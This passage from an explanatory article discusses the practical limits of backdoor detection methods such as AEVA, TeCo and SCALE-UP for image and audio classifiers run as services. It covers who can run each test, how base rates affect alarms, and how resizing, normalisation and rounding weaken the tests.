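Model-level detection has the same problem, although backdoored models may be more common among suspect models than triggered images are among ordinary ones. AEVA correctly identified 91.7 per cent of backdoored CIFAR-10 models and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of clean ones. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, about one alarm in six would be correct. A buyer can run further tests on the flagged model, which is easier than investigating thousands of images.

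### Who can run each test

Input-level detection is easiest for the service operator, who sees every input and can send copies through the model in batches. But the operator usually has the scores and often the weights, which allow other tests. Hard-label detection is most useful to an operator who runs a sealed model from a supplier. It doesn't protect customers from an operator who planted the backdoor.

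A customer can screen inputs before relying on the answers. For example, a company that sends pictures from its door cameras to a face-recognition service can also send brightened copies. The company pays for the extra queries. It learns nothing about attacks on other customers because it sees only its own pictures.

An outside auditor can run AEVA or Model X-ray with a set of clean images and an ordinary account, if the budget and rate limit allow it. Wang and colleagues also describe STEP's user as an external auditor, but STEP judges individual recordings, so the operator or a customer would have to pass live recordings to the auditor. This may raise privacy problems.

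Customers and auditors have to trust that the service uses the same model for test queries as for ordinary ones. Seventy-five corrupted copies of one picture are easy to recognise, and a dishonest operator could send them to a clean model. AEVA uses the same method as someone trying to build adversarial examples, so a service that blocks such attempts might also block the auditor.

### Changes the service makes before classification

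An operator may resize, crop or compress each picture before the model receives it. The customer sees only their uploaded picture and the returned class, so they may not know that these steps have weakened the test. Similarly, a service that normalises each recording separately cancels the volume changes that the audio version of SCALE-UP relies on.

Resizing can weaken the noise that TeCo adds to an image. If a service shrinks a picture from 1,000 to 224 pixels across by averaging, each new pixel combines about 20 old ones. Independent noise in those pixels partly cancels out, and its typical size falls by more than three quarters. The customer might then think that a label stayed the same under strong noise when the model received only weak noise.

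AEVA faces a more basic problem if the service accepts only ordinary image files. To estimate gradients, Guo and colleagues multiply random directions by a step of 0.01, but they don't specify the length of those directions. If each has length 1, as in HopSkipJumpAttack, the step changes a typical value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.0002. Neighbouring brightness levels in an image file are about 0.004 apart, so rounding would erase nearly all these changes. The 200 copies would be almost identical and would usually get the same label.

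AEVA subtracts the average response before combining the directions. If all 200 labels are the same, every response equals the average, so the estimated gradient is zero and the auditor has paid for 200 queries without learning which way the boundary faces. Rounding would not erase larger steps, but they make the estimate less accurate where the boundary curves.

The operator can avoid these problems by altering the input after resizing and normalisation, just before it enters the network, but customers and outside auditors can't.
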